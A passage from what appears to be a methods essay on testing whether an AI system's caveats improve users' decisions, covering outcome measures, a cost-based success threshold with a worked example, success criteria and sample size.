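All groups should be able to search the web, and those with the AI should also be able to ask it follow-up questions. A small payment for each right decision gives people a reason to take care. Bo and colleagues used such bonuses in their experiment, where they came to at most 20% of the pay. Each participant would answer 20 questions a week for four weeks, so the company can see whether people stop noticing the caveats.

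The main measure is the share of final decisions that are right. The company should also record how often people accept wrong answers or reject right ones, how many checks they make and how long they take. It should count serious errors separately. It can ask people about trust, but shouldn't base any decision on a change in trust.

The threshold for success should come from the costs, and the company should fix it before the test begins. If a right decision is worth V, a wrong one costs L and a check costs C, the caveats are worthwhile when

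rise in the share of right decisions > (extra checks per answer) × C ÷ (V + L)

In the worked example, warnings led to 22 extra checks per 100 answers. With V at 10, L at 90 and C at 5, the share of right decisions must rise by more than 0.22 × 5 ÷ 100, or 1.1 percentage points, to justify those checks. The rise from 80% to 81% falls just short. If L, the loss from a wrong answer, is only 10, the threshold is 5.5 points, and the company would need much better warnings to justify the interruptions.

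I would count the placed caveats as a success only if four things hold:

- The whole margin of error for the gain lies above the threshold.
- The placed caveats beat the random ones.
- The gain is still there in the fourth week.
- People accept no more serious errors among the answers without a caveat than the group with no warnings does.

The last condition guards against users who take the absence of a caveat as a guarantee.

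The size of the test depends on the gain the company hopes to find. If caveats really raise the share of right decisions from 80% to 85%, a test with about 1,500 independent decisions per group would show four times out of five that the gain exceeds 1.1 points. But one person's decisions tend to resemble each other, so about 100 people per group, making 80 decisions each, would be safer. If the true gain is only two points, the company would need about 30,000 independent decisions per group. A small developer can't afford that and would do better to spend the money on a larger improvement, such as a reference page that makes checking quick.

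A company with millions of users could then assign caveats at random in the live product. Its logs would record whether people open a link or ask another question, but as *Signals, Evidence, and Context* points out, conversation records don't capture most of what users believe and decide. The pharmacy would have to contact a sample of customers a few days later and ask whether they took the tablets.
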